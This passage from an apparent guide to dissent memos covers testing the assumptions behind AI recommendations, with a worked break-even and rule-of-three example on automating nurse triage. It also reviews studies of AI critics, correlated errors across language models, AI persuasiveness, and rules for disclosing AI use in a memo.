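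The dissenter should let people check and correct her account of their views before it reaches the decision owner. *Justice After Identity* argues that when an AI represents people's perspectives, those people must also be able to contest how much weight their perspectives receive and take part in the institutions that act on the AI's recommendations. A dissent memo can't provide that, so if the decision could seriously harm people, the dissenter should recommend a proper consultation and not present five telephone calls as a consultation.

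Sometimes the dissenter can't ask the people whose views are missing because the decision is confidential, as with a merger or a plan to cut jobs. She can instead look at past complaints and earlier consultations, or speak to a representative who has agreed to keep the matter private. In the memo, she should then name the people she couldn't ask and say what they might know that would change the decision. She can also propose a date for asking them, before the organisation takes any step it can't reverse.

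## Testing the assumptions the decision rests on

The third question in a dissent memo is which assumptions are fragile. It can be the hardest to answer, because people stop noticing an assumption once they have worked with it for a while. Many unwelcome surprises come from assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making, according to the research institute RAND's page for James Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002).

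Two methods for finding such assumptions come from intelligence and military work. In a key assumptions check, analysts list everything that must be true for a judgment to hold, then challenge each item. Assumption-based planning starts with a similar list but also covers what to do in case an assumption fails.

### Listing what has to be true

*RT Handbook v6*, a US Army manual for staff who challenge their own side's plans, suggests spending an hour or two on the check and divides it into four steps:

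1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise it needs, stated or unstated.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and note what would undermine them.

The second step is the difficult one. The *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a British defence guide, advises looking for phrases such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown", which often hide an assumption. That helps with prose, but an AI's recommendation may give only a number. The estimate "Closing Milldale adds 40 seconds" depends on the bridge being open, but it contains no such phrase.

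*Assumption-Based Planning*, an earlier RAND report (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), suggests starting from the choices in a plan and asking what would make each one right. An army's decision to favour attack over defence reveals more about its assumptions than a promise to train excellent soldiers, because any army would make that promise, while favouring attack makes sense only in some circumstances. The fleet manager could likewise ask what would have to be true for Ashby Road to be the better station to close.

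Dewar and colleagues also count many apparent facts as assumptions, such as the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, which rests on indirect measurement. A forecaster's average journey time also rests on indirect measurement if it comes from tracking logs with gaps.

### From a list to precautions

The dissenter looks for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the decision would change were it false. Dewar and colleagues called such assumptions "important", and Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, called them "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if something that could plausibly happen within the planning period would make it false.

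An assumption can concern an important subject without being load-bearing. When RAND applied the method to the US Army's plans, one assumption was that the army would fight alongside other nations' forces. That mattered to the army, but its plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the whole concept would have been in trouble if they didn't.

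The team found 23 assumptions in those plans, 15 stated and eight unstated. Among the examples they published, they judged only the unstated ones to be arguably load-bearing. This is the team's own judgment from one project, but it is a good reason to look beyond the assumptions an AI lists.

The team looked for vulnerable assumptions by asking 16 experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Before advising the army, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions showed what they thought might change. A dissenter could ask colleagues to imagine returning after two years away and having to decide about Milldale. Somebody would probably ask whether the bridge was still open. Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may do this step better than insiders, though insiders are essential for making the first list. If the list gets too long, they rank the assumptions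 by importance multiplied by the chance of failure.

The remaining steps are precautions. A signpost is an observable event or figure, chosen in advance, that shows an assumption is failing. A shaping action makes the failure less likely, or more likely if the organisation would welcome it. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the failure.

Dewar and colleagues retell an example in which the oil company Shell was considering a platform costing billions of dollars in the Troll gas field. The case for the platform assumed that gas prices would hold. Western Europe had an informal agreement to buy no more than 35% of its gas and oil from the Soviet Union, and Shell's planners worried that better relations would end the agreement and let in cheap Soviet gas. So they identified people who might lead Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for such people to gain power.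 The example illustrates a signpost well, but it is weak evidence that signposts work, because people retell the cases that came true and the account doesn't detail how Shell responded.

### What the evaluations found

There is little evidence that these methods improve judgment. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and instead judge it by whether planners find it useful. But people can find a method useful without making better decisions.

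US intelligence agencies have promoted the key assumptions check and other structured techniques since their failure over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found in 2014 that no agency they studied routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. Earlier experiments on other structured techniques had mixed results, and none tested the assumptions check itself. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. A technique for comparing competing explanations reduced bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

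The three researchers also read 29 CIA papers as a pilot. Only six explicitly used structured techniques, and one of those was built around an assumptions check. That paper covered four assumptions behind a widely shared view, the evidence for each and what would follow if it was wrong. The researchers thought this improved the paper's analysis of what could happen next. They found that papers with structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue.

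This is only modest support, because the researchers knew which papers used the techniques and judged the papers by professional standards, not by what later happened. Analysts who used the techniques may also have had more time to think, which could itself have improved their papers. Many analysts told the researchers that the techniques took too long, and the researchers warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if they become a box-checking exercise. Similarly, in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, described earlier, people who had to name an assumption behind an AI's plan did not accept significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who got no question.

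Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques are worthwhile even if they improve accuracy only modestly, because they leave a record that others can review. That is a reasonable defence of using them in a dissent memo, which has to leave such a record anyway. Nobody has settled whether listing assumptions improves people's judgement, but anyone can check arithmetic, so a dissenter also has a reason to put numbers on the assumptions.

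### Where the saving disappears

In another invented case, nurses on a health service's telephone line do triage, deciding how urgently each caller needs care. An AI system recommends automating triage for 40,000 calls a year, which would save $12 a call, or $480,000 a year. In a pilot of 2,000 calls, nurses reviewed every answer the software gave and found no emergencies that it had missed and a nurse would have caught. The recommendation relies on this result as proof that the change is safe.

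The dissenter starts with break-even analysis, which finds the value of an assumption at which a plan stops being worthwhile. The finance team puts the cost of each extra missed emergency at $50,000. The saving therefore vanishes at

$480,000 / $50,000 = 9.6 extra misses a year

This is 0.024% of calls, or about one in 4,200.

| Extra misses as a share of calls | Extra misses a year | Yearly result |
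|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | gain of $480,000 |
| 0.01% | 4 | gain of $280,000 |
| 0.024% | 9.6 | zero |
| 0.03% | 12 | loss of $120,000 |
| 0.15% | 60 | loss of $2,520,000 |

A difference of two calls in 10,000 separates a healthy gain from a loss, so the memo needs to address whether the pilot can distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.03%.

### What 2,000 clean calls can show

It can't, and a short calculation shows why. If the chance of an extra miss on each call is *r*, the chance of getting through *n* calls without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits reasonably well with a clean pilot, the dissenter looks for the *r* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

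(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an event never occurs in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the pilot, that limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The clean result therefore rules out only rates above 0.15%, more than six times the break-even rate.

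Surgeons have made the same mistake as the nurse line's AI. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The results were still compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 in the most reassuring series and 120 in 1,000 in the least reassuring. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such series.

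To exclude the break-even rate of 0.024%, the service would need about 3/0.00024 = 12,500 calls without an extra miss, which is nearly four months of the calls it plans to move. Even if the software's true rate was an acceptable 0.01%, it would pass this test only 29% of the time. One miss in a longer trial would therefore not prove that the plan was bad, but the service would then need nearly 20,000 calls in total to exclude the break-even rate.

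The dissenter could misuse the rule too, by entering the upper 95% limit of 0.15% in the finance team's spreadsheet and announcing a loss of $2.5 million. The pilot has barely ruled out a rate that high, so the limit is a poor estimate of the true rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using an upper 95% limit to be conservative can backfire in decision calculations, and recommend using all the available information instead.

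A fairer calculation compares the rates that people find plausible. The pilot had an 82% chance of showing no extra misses if the rate was 0.01%, and a 55% chance if it was 0.03%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now think 0.01% about 60% likely, which gives the plan an expected gain of about $120,000 a year. The pilot is some evidence for the plan, but much weaker evidence than "no extra misses" suggests.

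### Whether the pilot resembles the service

The rule of three also requires independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. For the nurse line, this means the callers, the software and the way nurses look for misses all have to stay much the same.

Suppose that the pilot ran on weekdays from nine to five, but 30% of the 40,000 calls come at night or at weekends, when callers are sicker. If the rate of extra misses is 0.01% by day and 0.09% at other times, the service should expect

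28,000 × 0.0001 + 12,000 × 0.0009 = 13.6 extra misses a year

These would cost $680,000, so the plan would lose $200,000. Another 10,500 clean daytime calls would bring the total to 12,500 without revealing any of this. But if the service moved only the 28,000 daytime calls, it would save $336,000 and expect 2.8 extra misses, for a net gain of $196,000. By questioning who was in the pilot, the dissenter has found a plan that is better than both the AI's plan and making no change.

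Software errors also tend to repeat. If the system doesn't recognise a heart attack when the caller describes it as indigestion, it will probably make the same mistake with the next such caller. A pilot in which nobody used that word would miss the problem. A software update can also change the error rate, so calls handled without error by the old version may be weak evidence that the new one is reliable.

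Finally, a miss counts only if someone notices it. If the nurses' review catches only half of the extra misses, the 2,000 calls rule out only rates above 0.3%. The dissenter should ask whether the service followed up with callers, for example through hospital records, or only had a nurse read the transcript.

### The $50,000

The break-even rate is the saving per call divided by the cost of an extra miss, or $12/$50,000. The miss rate is a fact that the service could in principle measure, but the $50,000 is partly a judgment about what a life or an injury is worth. Changing it moves the break-even rate and the number of clean calls needed to exclude that rate:

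| Cost of one extra miss | Break-even misses a year | Break-even rate | Clean calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 24 | 0.06% | 5,000 |
| $50,000 | 9.6 | 0.024% | 12,500 |
| $200,000 | 2.4 | 0.006% | 50,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.48 | 0.0012% | 250,000 |

At $1 million, the trial would take more than six years, so no practical pilot could settle the matter.

The dissenter should ask where the figure of $50,000 a miss came from. The finance team may have averaged past compensation payments, which leave out families who never claimed. The figure would then measure the cost to the service and ignore most of the harm to the caller. If one extra miss in 20 leads to a death, using this figure means valuing that death at no more than $1 million, even if the other 19 callers come to no harm. The decision owner may be willing to defend that valuation, but should know that it is part of the recommendation.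 The dissenter doesn't need to supply the correct figure, only to state the cost per miss above which the plan fails and ask the decision owner whether he thinks the true cost is higher or lower.

### Signposts and hedges for the nurse line

If the service goes ahead, the memo should propose signposts. Dewar and colleagues want them to be unambiguous and hard to fake. "Concerns about safety" is too vague, and the supplier has a reason to report a good accuracy score. A better signpost would be three extra misses in a quarter, counted by a nurse who checks hospital records.

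With 10,000 calls a quarter, that signpost would appear in 58% of quarters if the true rate was 0.03%, and in 8% if it was 0.01%. Over a year, it would appear at least once 97% of the time at the bad rate, but also 28% of the time at the good one. It should therefore trigger a review, not an automatic return to nurses. A threshold of one miss would catch problems sooner but would raise a false alarm in most quarters. (Who watches the signposts, and for how long, belongs with the decision record, which a later section covers.)

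Sending every caller who mentions chest pain to a nurse would be a shaping action, because it makes extra misses less likely. Keeping enough nurses on contract to take over the calls again would be a hedge. The dissenter should include the cost of a hedge in the calculation. If the nurses cost $90,000 a year, the saving falls to $390,000 and the plan breaks even at 7.8 extra misses instead of 9.6. The hedge could still be worth buying, since without it the service might have to keep using software that it knew was missing emergencies.

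### Fragile or merely uncertain

An assumption whose value nobody knows is fragile if a plausible value would change the decision, and merely uncertain otherwise. To tell which it is, the dissenter needs the break-even value, where the decision would change, and a plausible range from someone who knows the subject. Ideally, that person should write down the range before seeing the break-even value.

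Suppose the best guess for extra misses on the nurse line is 0.01%. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their planned values.

| Assumption | Planned value | Plan stops paying | Plausible range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls moved each year | 40,000 | Never | 30,000 to 50,000 | Uncertain |
| Saving per call | $12 | Below $5 | $8 to $14 | Uncertain |
| Rate of extra misses | 0.01% | Above 0.024% | 0 to 0.15% | Fragile |
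| Cost of an extra miss | $50,000 | Above $120,000 | $20,000 to $1,000,000 | Fragile |

The estimated number of calls could be a quarter too high or too low, but this would change only the size of the gain. A meeting could easily spend half an hour on call volumes because everyone has an opinion about them, but that time would be better spent on the miss rate.

People's confidence is a poor guide to which is which. Everyone may feel sure that the supplier won't change the software and leave that assumption off the list, even though a single update could push the miss rate past 0.024%. One question in the US Army handbook is whether a key assumption is really a key uncertainty. If nobody can give a reason for believing a figure the decision depends on, the memo should present it as an open question, however often it has appeared in the papers.

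Two assumptions that look safe separately can also fail together. A saving of $8 a call is above its limit of $5, and a miss rate of 0.02% is below its limit of 0.024%. But at that miss rate, extra misses cost $10 a call, so the service would lose $2 on each call, or $80,000 a year. After testing each assumption alone, the dissenter should test them in pairs, with both at the pessimistic end of their ranges, starting with any two that could go wrong for the same reason. For example, if the software handles night calls poorly, it may miss more emergencies and also hand more callers back to nurses, which would reduce the saving.

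## Using AI to write or check the dissent

A language model can produce a page of objections to the nurse-line plan in under a minute, at almost no cost, and unlike an employee, it doesn't risk a career by objecting. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a study of AI critics for novice designers, notes that people assigned to object can struggle to argue points they don't believe, and that always playing the antagonist is hard on a team. Giving the role to software avoids that strain on the team.

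An AI model told to object will object to a sound recommendation as readily as to a bad one, so its objections are useful only if they help people tell the two apart. No published experiment seems to have tested whether they do when the model writes a dissent memo on a major decision. The closest experiments gave an AI critic to small groups in a text chat or to people working alone.

### An AI critic in a group chat

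Chiang and colleagues recruited 350 people online, who formed 120 groups and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group started with three members and judged eight defendants. For each defendant, members first made their own prediction from a short profile that listed facts such as age, race and criminal record. They then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and predicted again. The majority's final answer counted as the group's decision.

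The researchers deliberately made RiskComp faulty by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten prior crimes out of its training data. In the group task, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants had first practised on eight cases, none involving the kind of defendant left out of the training data, and RiskComp was correct on 75% of them. This put participants in much the same position as managers who know an AI only from familiar cases.

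Four sets of groups each had a different version of a GPT-3.5 critic, and a fifth set had no critic. The critic objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to the majority's first opinion. For each target, one version posted three short critiques at the start, and the other joined the conversation and challenged members who argued for the position it opposed.

Only the version of the critic that joined the conversation and objected to RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no critic. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (*p* = 0.047). Because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong answer is at most 50 percentage points, that is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half an extra correct decision in every eight. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.269, so the true effect could be close to zero. With four versions compared against the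 same control group, the chance of at least one such result would be up to 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) even if none of them worked.

The gain may not have come from less overreliance, either. When RiskComp was wrong, none of the four versions significantly changed how often groups followed it. The gain appeared mainly for defendants like those in RiskComp's training data. For other defendants, where groups most needed a critic, the interactive versions tended to reduce overreliance, but the effect was not statistically significant.

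One possible reason appears in the chat logs. One group's log includes a question from the critic about whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. The question came very close to the actual fault, but the group had no way to check it. The researchers had told the critic what RiskComp predicted but nothing about its training data, and they think more information might have helped. An organisation can supply that information. For example, it can tell the model that all of the ambulance forecaster's data come from years when the bridge was open, so that the critique can include a question about the bridge.

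The groups with the most successful critic rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups that got one-off critiques of RiskComp. They also rated the information from their teammates as less useful than groups without a critic did (3.8 compared with 4.4). Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument made people uncomfortable. An organisation that chose its AI critic by a satisfaction survey might reject the version that worked best. Some of the irritation, though, arose because the critic sometimes repeated itself or asked for facts that the profiles didn't contain, and people began to ignore it or make fun of it.

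GPT-3.5 is now outdated. A current model would probably repeat itself less and notice more contradictions, but it might also argue more convincingly against correct advice. No direct replication seems to exist, so nobody knows whether the effect would grow, shrink or reverse.

### Objecting or laying out the evidence

An AI doesn't have to choose between recommending and objecting. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People were right about 80% of the time without help. Some worked with an AI that was right 90% of the time and others with one that was right 65% of the time, and the researchers told them which. Everyone answered first and then saw the AI in one of three roles:

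- The recommender gave its own answer and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyser highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two as likely, but recommended neither.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only the words that counted against the person's answer and suggested another category, even when the AI's own prediction matched the person's.

With the better AI, people were most accurate when it acted as a recommender. With the worse AI, they tended to be most accurate when it acted as an analyser, although the advantage was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate. Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, however good the AI was. People were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate.

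This devil's advocate argued against the person's choice, whereas a dissenter argues against the AI's. The experiment was also small, with just over 20 people in each of six conditions, and the AI's "arguments" were only highlighted words. Still, one would expect this result from a critic that objects to everything, because its objections carry no information about whether the answer is wrong.

A dissenter can borrow the analyser's method of weighing the evidence for and against every option. After writing her own objections, the fleet manager could ask a model for the evidence for and against closing each of the five stations. If the case against closing Ashby Road is as strong as the case against closing Milldale, she has learned that closing any station is unpleasant, which is not a reason to change the recommendation.

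### When AI speaks for a junior colleague

AI could also help someone who already disagrees but is afraid to say so. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer an ambitious one.

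In some discussions, an AI wrote and posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In others, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The counterarguments the AI wrote itself were meant to hide which messages came from the junior. The table gives the juniors' average ratings out of 7. Psychological safety means feeling free to disagree.

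| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, but no safer. Having the AI relay juniors' opinions as its own was meant to protect them, but it had the opposite effect. Juniors tended to write more when they had the relay, but then saw seniors ignore their points. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". Juniors also couldn't defend a relayed opinion without revealing that it was theirs.

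The final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether any group decided better, and its main findings rest on 24 juniors. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, report that GPT-4o's counterarguments also raised satisfaction among 48 people in 12 groups. But the two papers have nearly identical designs and may share participants, so the earlier one shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

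If a dispatcher knows that crews can't find the hill villages at night but doesn't want to tell the chief executive, the fleet manager can check the fact and put it in her memo under her own name. This is better than an anonymous message from a chatbot because it is harder to ignore.

### Why a second model is not an independent critic

Having one company's model check another's recommendation works well only if the two models make different mistakes, and several recent measurements suggest that they often make the same ones.

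Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

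Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A different supplier also doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public statement links the two.

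Later studies found similar patterns in tasks closer to professional work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

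Models sometimes give the same wrong answer because the question makes it tempting, and it might mislead people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing how often each pair's wrong answers match against the rate among the other models on the same question. This adjustment helps explain why two models are alike, but a dissenter who relies on the second model has a problem either way, because it repeats the first model's mistake.

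Suppose that a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 100 wrong, and that a second model with the same accuracy checks them all. If *p* is the chance that each model is wrong and *k* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that the second model repeats a given mistake is

*p* + *k* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.10 and *k* = 0.77, this is 0.10 + 0.77 × 0.90, or about 79%.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.77 |
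|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations the second model disputes | 90 | 21 |
| Wrong recommendations it endorses | 10 | 79 |
| Right recommendations it disputes | 90 | 21 |
| Chance of error when the models agree | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Chance of error when they disagree | 50% | 50% |

The 0.77 comes from probability forecasts, so it may not carry over to yes-or-no decisions. If it did, agreement between the two models would reduce the chance of error only from 10% to about 8%. A board that read "confirmed by a second AI" would probably assume a much larger reduction.

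Using one model to mark another's work has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, that model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also marked stronger models' correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. A model asked to check a dissent memo could likewise remove a valid objection that the recommending AI had missed.

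The second model will be more useful if it has different information from the first. If both models are given only the same two pages about Milldale, neither will have information about the bridge repairs, however different their designs. Giving the second model the council's list of roadworks would be better.

### Panels and debates

The best argument for consulting several models, also shown in the table, is that disagreement raises the chance of error from 10% to 50%, whether or not the models' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.77, the two would disagree on only about 41 of the 1,000 recommendations, so a person could look into all of them. This check takes little work and is worth doing, provided that nobody assumes a recommendation is correct because the models agree, since they would agree on 79 of the 100 mistakes.

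*Why consensus is not verification*, Engelland's article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, describes Perplexity's Model Council, a commercial product that sends a question to Claude, GPT and Gemini and has a fourth model combine their answers. Users should take disagreement between the three as a sign to slow down. Engelland later calls agreement among AI advisers a "green light", but the article's earlier warning that agreement may only reflect shared blind spots is better advice.

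Giving one model several roles is cheaper still. Engelland describes how Zafar Khan, an enterprise architect at Thomson Reuters, built two AI advisers on a single model and gave them different priorities. The advisers reached different conclusions about a deal by the manufacturer Eaton. Using two advisers can bring out considerations that one would leave out, but Engelland points out that both have the same training and blind spots. Their disagreement may also reflect their instructions more than the deal itself.

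A majority vote can discard correct answers that only a few panel members gave. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers must have been lucky, since 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right one. Even so, a lawyer who looked up each distinct answer could have found many correct ones that lost the vote. A dissenter should therefore collect the panel's different objections and check them herself. If a model merges them into a summary first, it may drop an objection that only one panel member raised.

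In AI debate, models argue for competing answers or criticise each other's, and a person or another model then decides. This is appealing because checking a flaw is often easier than finding it, so a reader who missed a weak step may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Engelland reports that debate has consistently improved accuracy on reasoning tasks compared with a single model, and that researchers at the University of Göttingen found three to be a good number of participants. This is a second-hand summary in a trade article. Reasoning tasks also usually contain all the facts needed to solve them, but the Milldale records lacked a fact the models needed. They show the bridge as open, so two models working from them could debate response times at length without either mentioning the repairs.

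### A winning objection may be wrong

Debate also depends on the better argument winning, and AI can now win without having the better argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

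The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, each a semifinalist or better at a big international tournament. They voted on which policies to argue for, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Another eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, didn't close the gap. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

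The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

These experiments measured how far people changed their minds, on policy questions with no agreed right answer. A decision owner who changes their mind after reading an AI's objection may have learned something true, or the AI may just have been very persuasive. A length limit might help, since three claims on one page are easier to check than 40 claims on twelve pages. But nobody seems to have tested this on dissent memos, which people read rather than discuss in a live chat.

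Persuasiveness can turn a useful memo into a harmful one. For the earlier large decision, a $10,000 memo that overturned 30% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones gained $95,000. Suppose that an AI-written memo costs only $4,000 but persuades the decision owner 40% of the time, whether or not the recommendation is sound. With everything else unchanged, the expected result is

0.10 × 0.40 × $5,000,000 − 0.90 × 0.40 × $1,000,000 − $4,000 = −$164,000

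The AI's memo is cheaper and overturns more of the wrong recommendations, but the organisation would be better off without it.

### Rules for using AI in a dissent memo

None of these experiments tested a division of labour between a dissenter and an AI, so the one suggested here is a starting point based on reasoning. The AI can search more widely and reduce typing, while the dissenter remains responsible for every statement in the memo.

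| Part of the work | What AI may do | What the dissenter must do |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | Suggest causes she missed, after she has run her own premortem | Choose the most serious and turn each into a claim someone can check |
| Missing perspectives | Suggest people to ask | Speak to them, and keep simulated quotations out |
| Assumptions | Set up a calculation and vary its inputs | Rework the break-even value and trace each input to its source |
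| Documents | Find passages that contradict the recommendation | Open each passage and read what surrounds it |
| Wording | Shorten and tidy the draft | Check that "two of the three homes" hasn't become "the homes" |

The dissenter can leave in a point she couldn't verify in time only if she marks it as unverified and explains what check it needs. Asking the same model whether its own objection is correct doesn't count as a check. Asking another model isn't enough either, because models often share errors.

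A simple test is whether she can answer questions about every point without going back to the AI. If the chief executive asks why the tracking signal drops out on the hill roads and she has no idea, the point isn't ready.

The memo should disclose:

- which model and version she used, and whether the recommending system is built on the same model or comes from the same company;
- what documents and instructions she gave it;
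- which points it suggested first;
- how many objections it produced and how many she kept.

The last item matters because a long enough list of objections will usually contain something alarming. If each unfounded objection has a 5% chance of passing a quick check, the chance that at least one of 14 will pass is about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A decision owner who knows that the objection that passed was one of 14 may reasonably ask for a more thorough check.

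The fleet manager's disclosure could be three sentences long: "I wrote points 1 and 2 before using any AI. Point 3 came from a different supplier's language model, which I gave the call data and the council's roadworks list. It produced 14 objections, of which I checked five and kept one." She should attach the prompts and state the model's version.

Disclosing the AI's role may lead some readers to dismiss a good point, as the seniors did in Lee's experiment. Putting the evidence beside the objection should reduce that risk, since the council's closure notice is just as convincing whether a person or an AI found it. If the AI's role were hidden, the decision owner couldn't tell whether an objection that looked independent came from the same model as the recommendation.

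## Answering the dissent and recording the decision

The decision owner has to answer every point in the memo, so the dissenter should keep it to one page and number her points. She can attach calculations and documents. Nobody has tested the form below. The dissenter has filled it in for the nurse line, where software would replace nurses in deciding how urgently callers need care.

| Part of the form | What the dissenter writes |
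|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Whether to let software triage 40,000 calls a year. The director of operations decides. |
| Best case for the recommendation | It saves $12 a call, or $480,000 a year. In a pilot of 2,000 calls, nurses found no emergency that the software had missed and a nurse would have caught. |
| 1. How it could fail | The pilot ran on weekdays from nine to five, but 30% of calls come at night or at weekends, when callers are sicker. If the software misses 0.01% by day and 0.09% at other times, we should expect 13.6 extra misses a year and a loss of $200,000. |
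| 2. Whose perspective is missing | The callers', once they have hung up. A nurse who reads a transcript can't tell what happened next. If the nurses caught only half of the extra misses, the pilot rules out only rates above 0.3%. I have not spoken to any callers. |
| 3. Fragile assumption: the miss rate | The plan stops paying at 0.024%. The pilot rules out only rates above 0.15%. We would need 12,500 clean calls to rule out 0.024%. |
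| 4. Fragile assumption: the cost of a miss | The $50,000 may leave out families who never claimed compensation. At a miss rate of 0.01%, the plan stops paying if a miss costs more than $120,000. |
| What I suggest | Move only the 28,000 daytime calls, which gains $196,000 a year at a miss rate of 0.01%. Review the plan if there are three extra misses in a quarter. |
| How sure I am | I believe points 2 and 3. The night-time rate in point 1 is a guess, and I haven't seen how the finance team reached its $50,000. |
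| Use of AI | None. |

The dissenter admits which figures are guesses because the decision owner would otherwise give them the same weight as the pilot's results. If he learned later that they were guesses, he might also stop trusting the rest of the page.

### Four possible replies

The decision owner writes one of four replies beside each number.

| Reply | What it commits him to | On the nurse line |
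|---|---|---|
| Accept | He agrees with the objection and does what it calls for. | Point 2: "A nurse will check hospital records for every caller in the pilot and in any further trial." |
| Change | He goes ahead with an altered plan. | Point 1: "The software will take only the 28,000 daytime calls." |
| Test first | He waits for a result, and says in advance which result would change his mind. | Point 3: "Nurses will keep reviewing daytime answers until we have 12,500 clean calls. One extra miss extends the trial to 20,000 calls. A second ends it." |
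| Reject with reasons | He keeps the plan as it is on this point, for a reason that somebody can check. | Point 4: "The $50,000 includes an allowance for families who never claimed. I attach the finance team's working." |

A good rejection usually contains a fact or document that the dissenter didn't have. "Noted" and "the finance team is confident" are inadequate replies because she can't check them. If the reply instead says that the finance team's figures already allow for the problem she raised, she can read the team's working and show that the reply is wrong if there is no such allowance.

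Testing first costs money because it delays the decision, though it appeals to decision owners because it offends nobody. The nurse line needs another 10,500 clean calls, which is four and a half months of daytime calls. If extra misses occur on only 0.01% of calls, the service gives up about $73,500 by waiting. A decision owner who chooses this reply should therefore name a person and a date as well as a result, because otherwise he has only postponed his answer.

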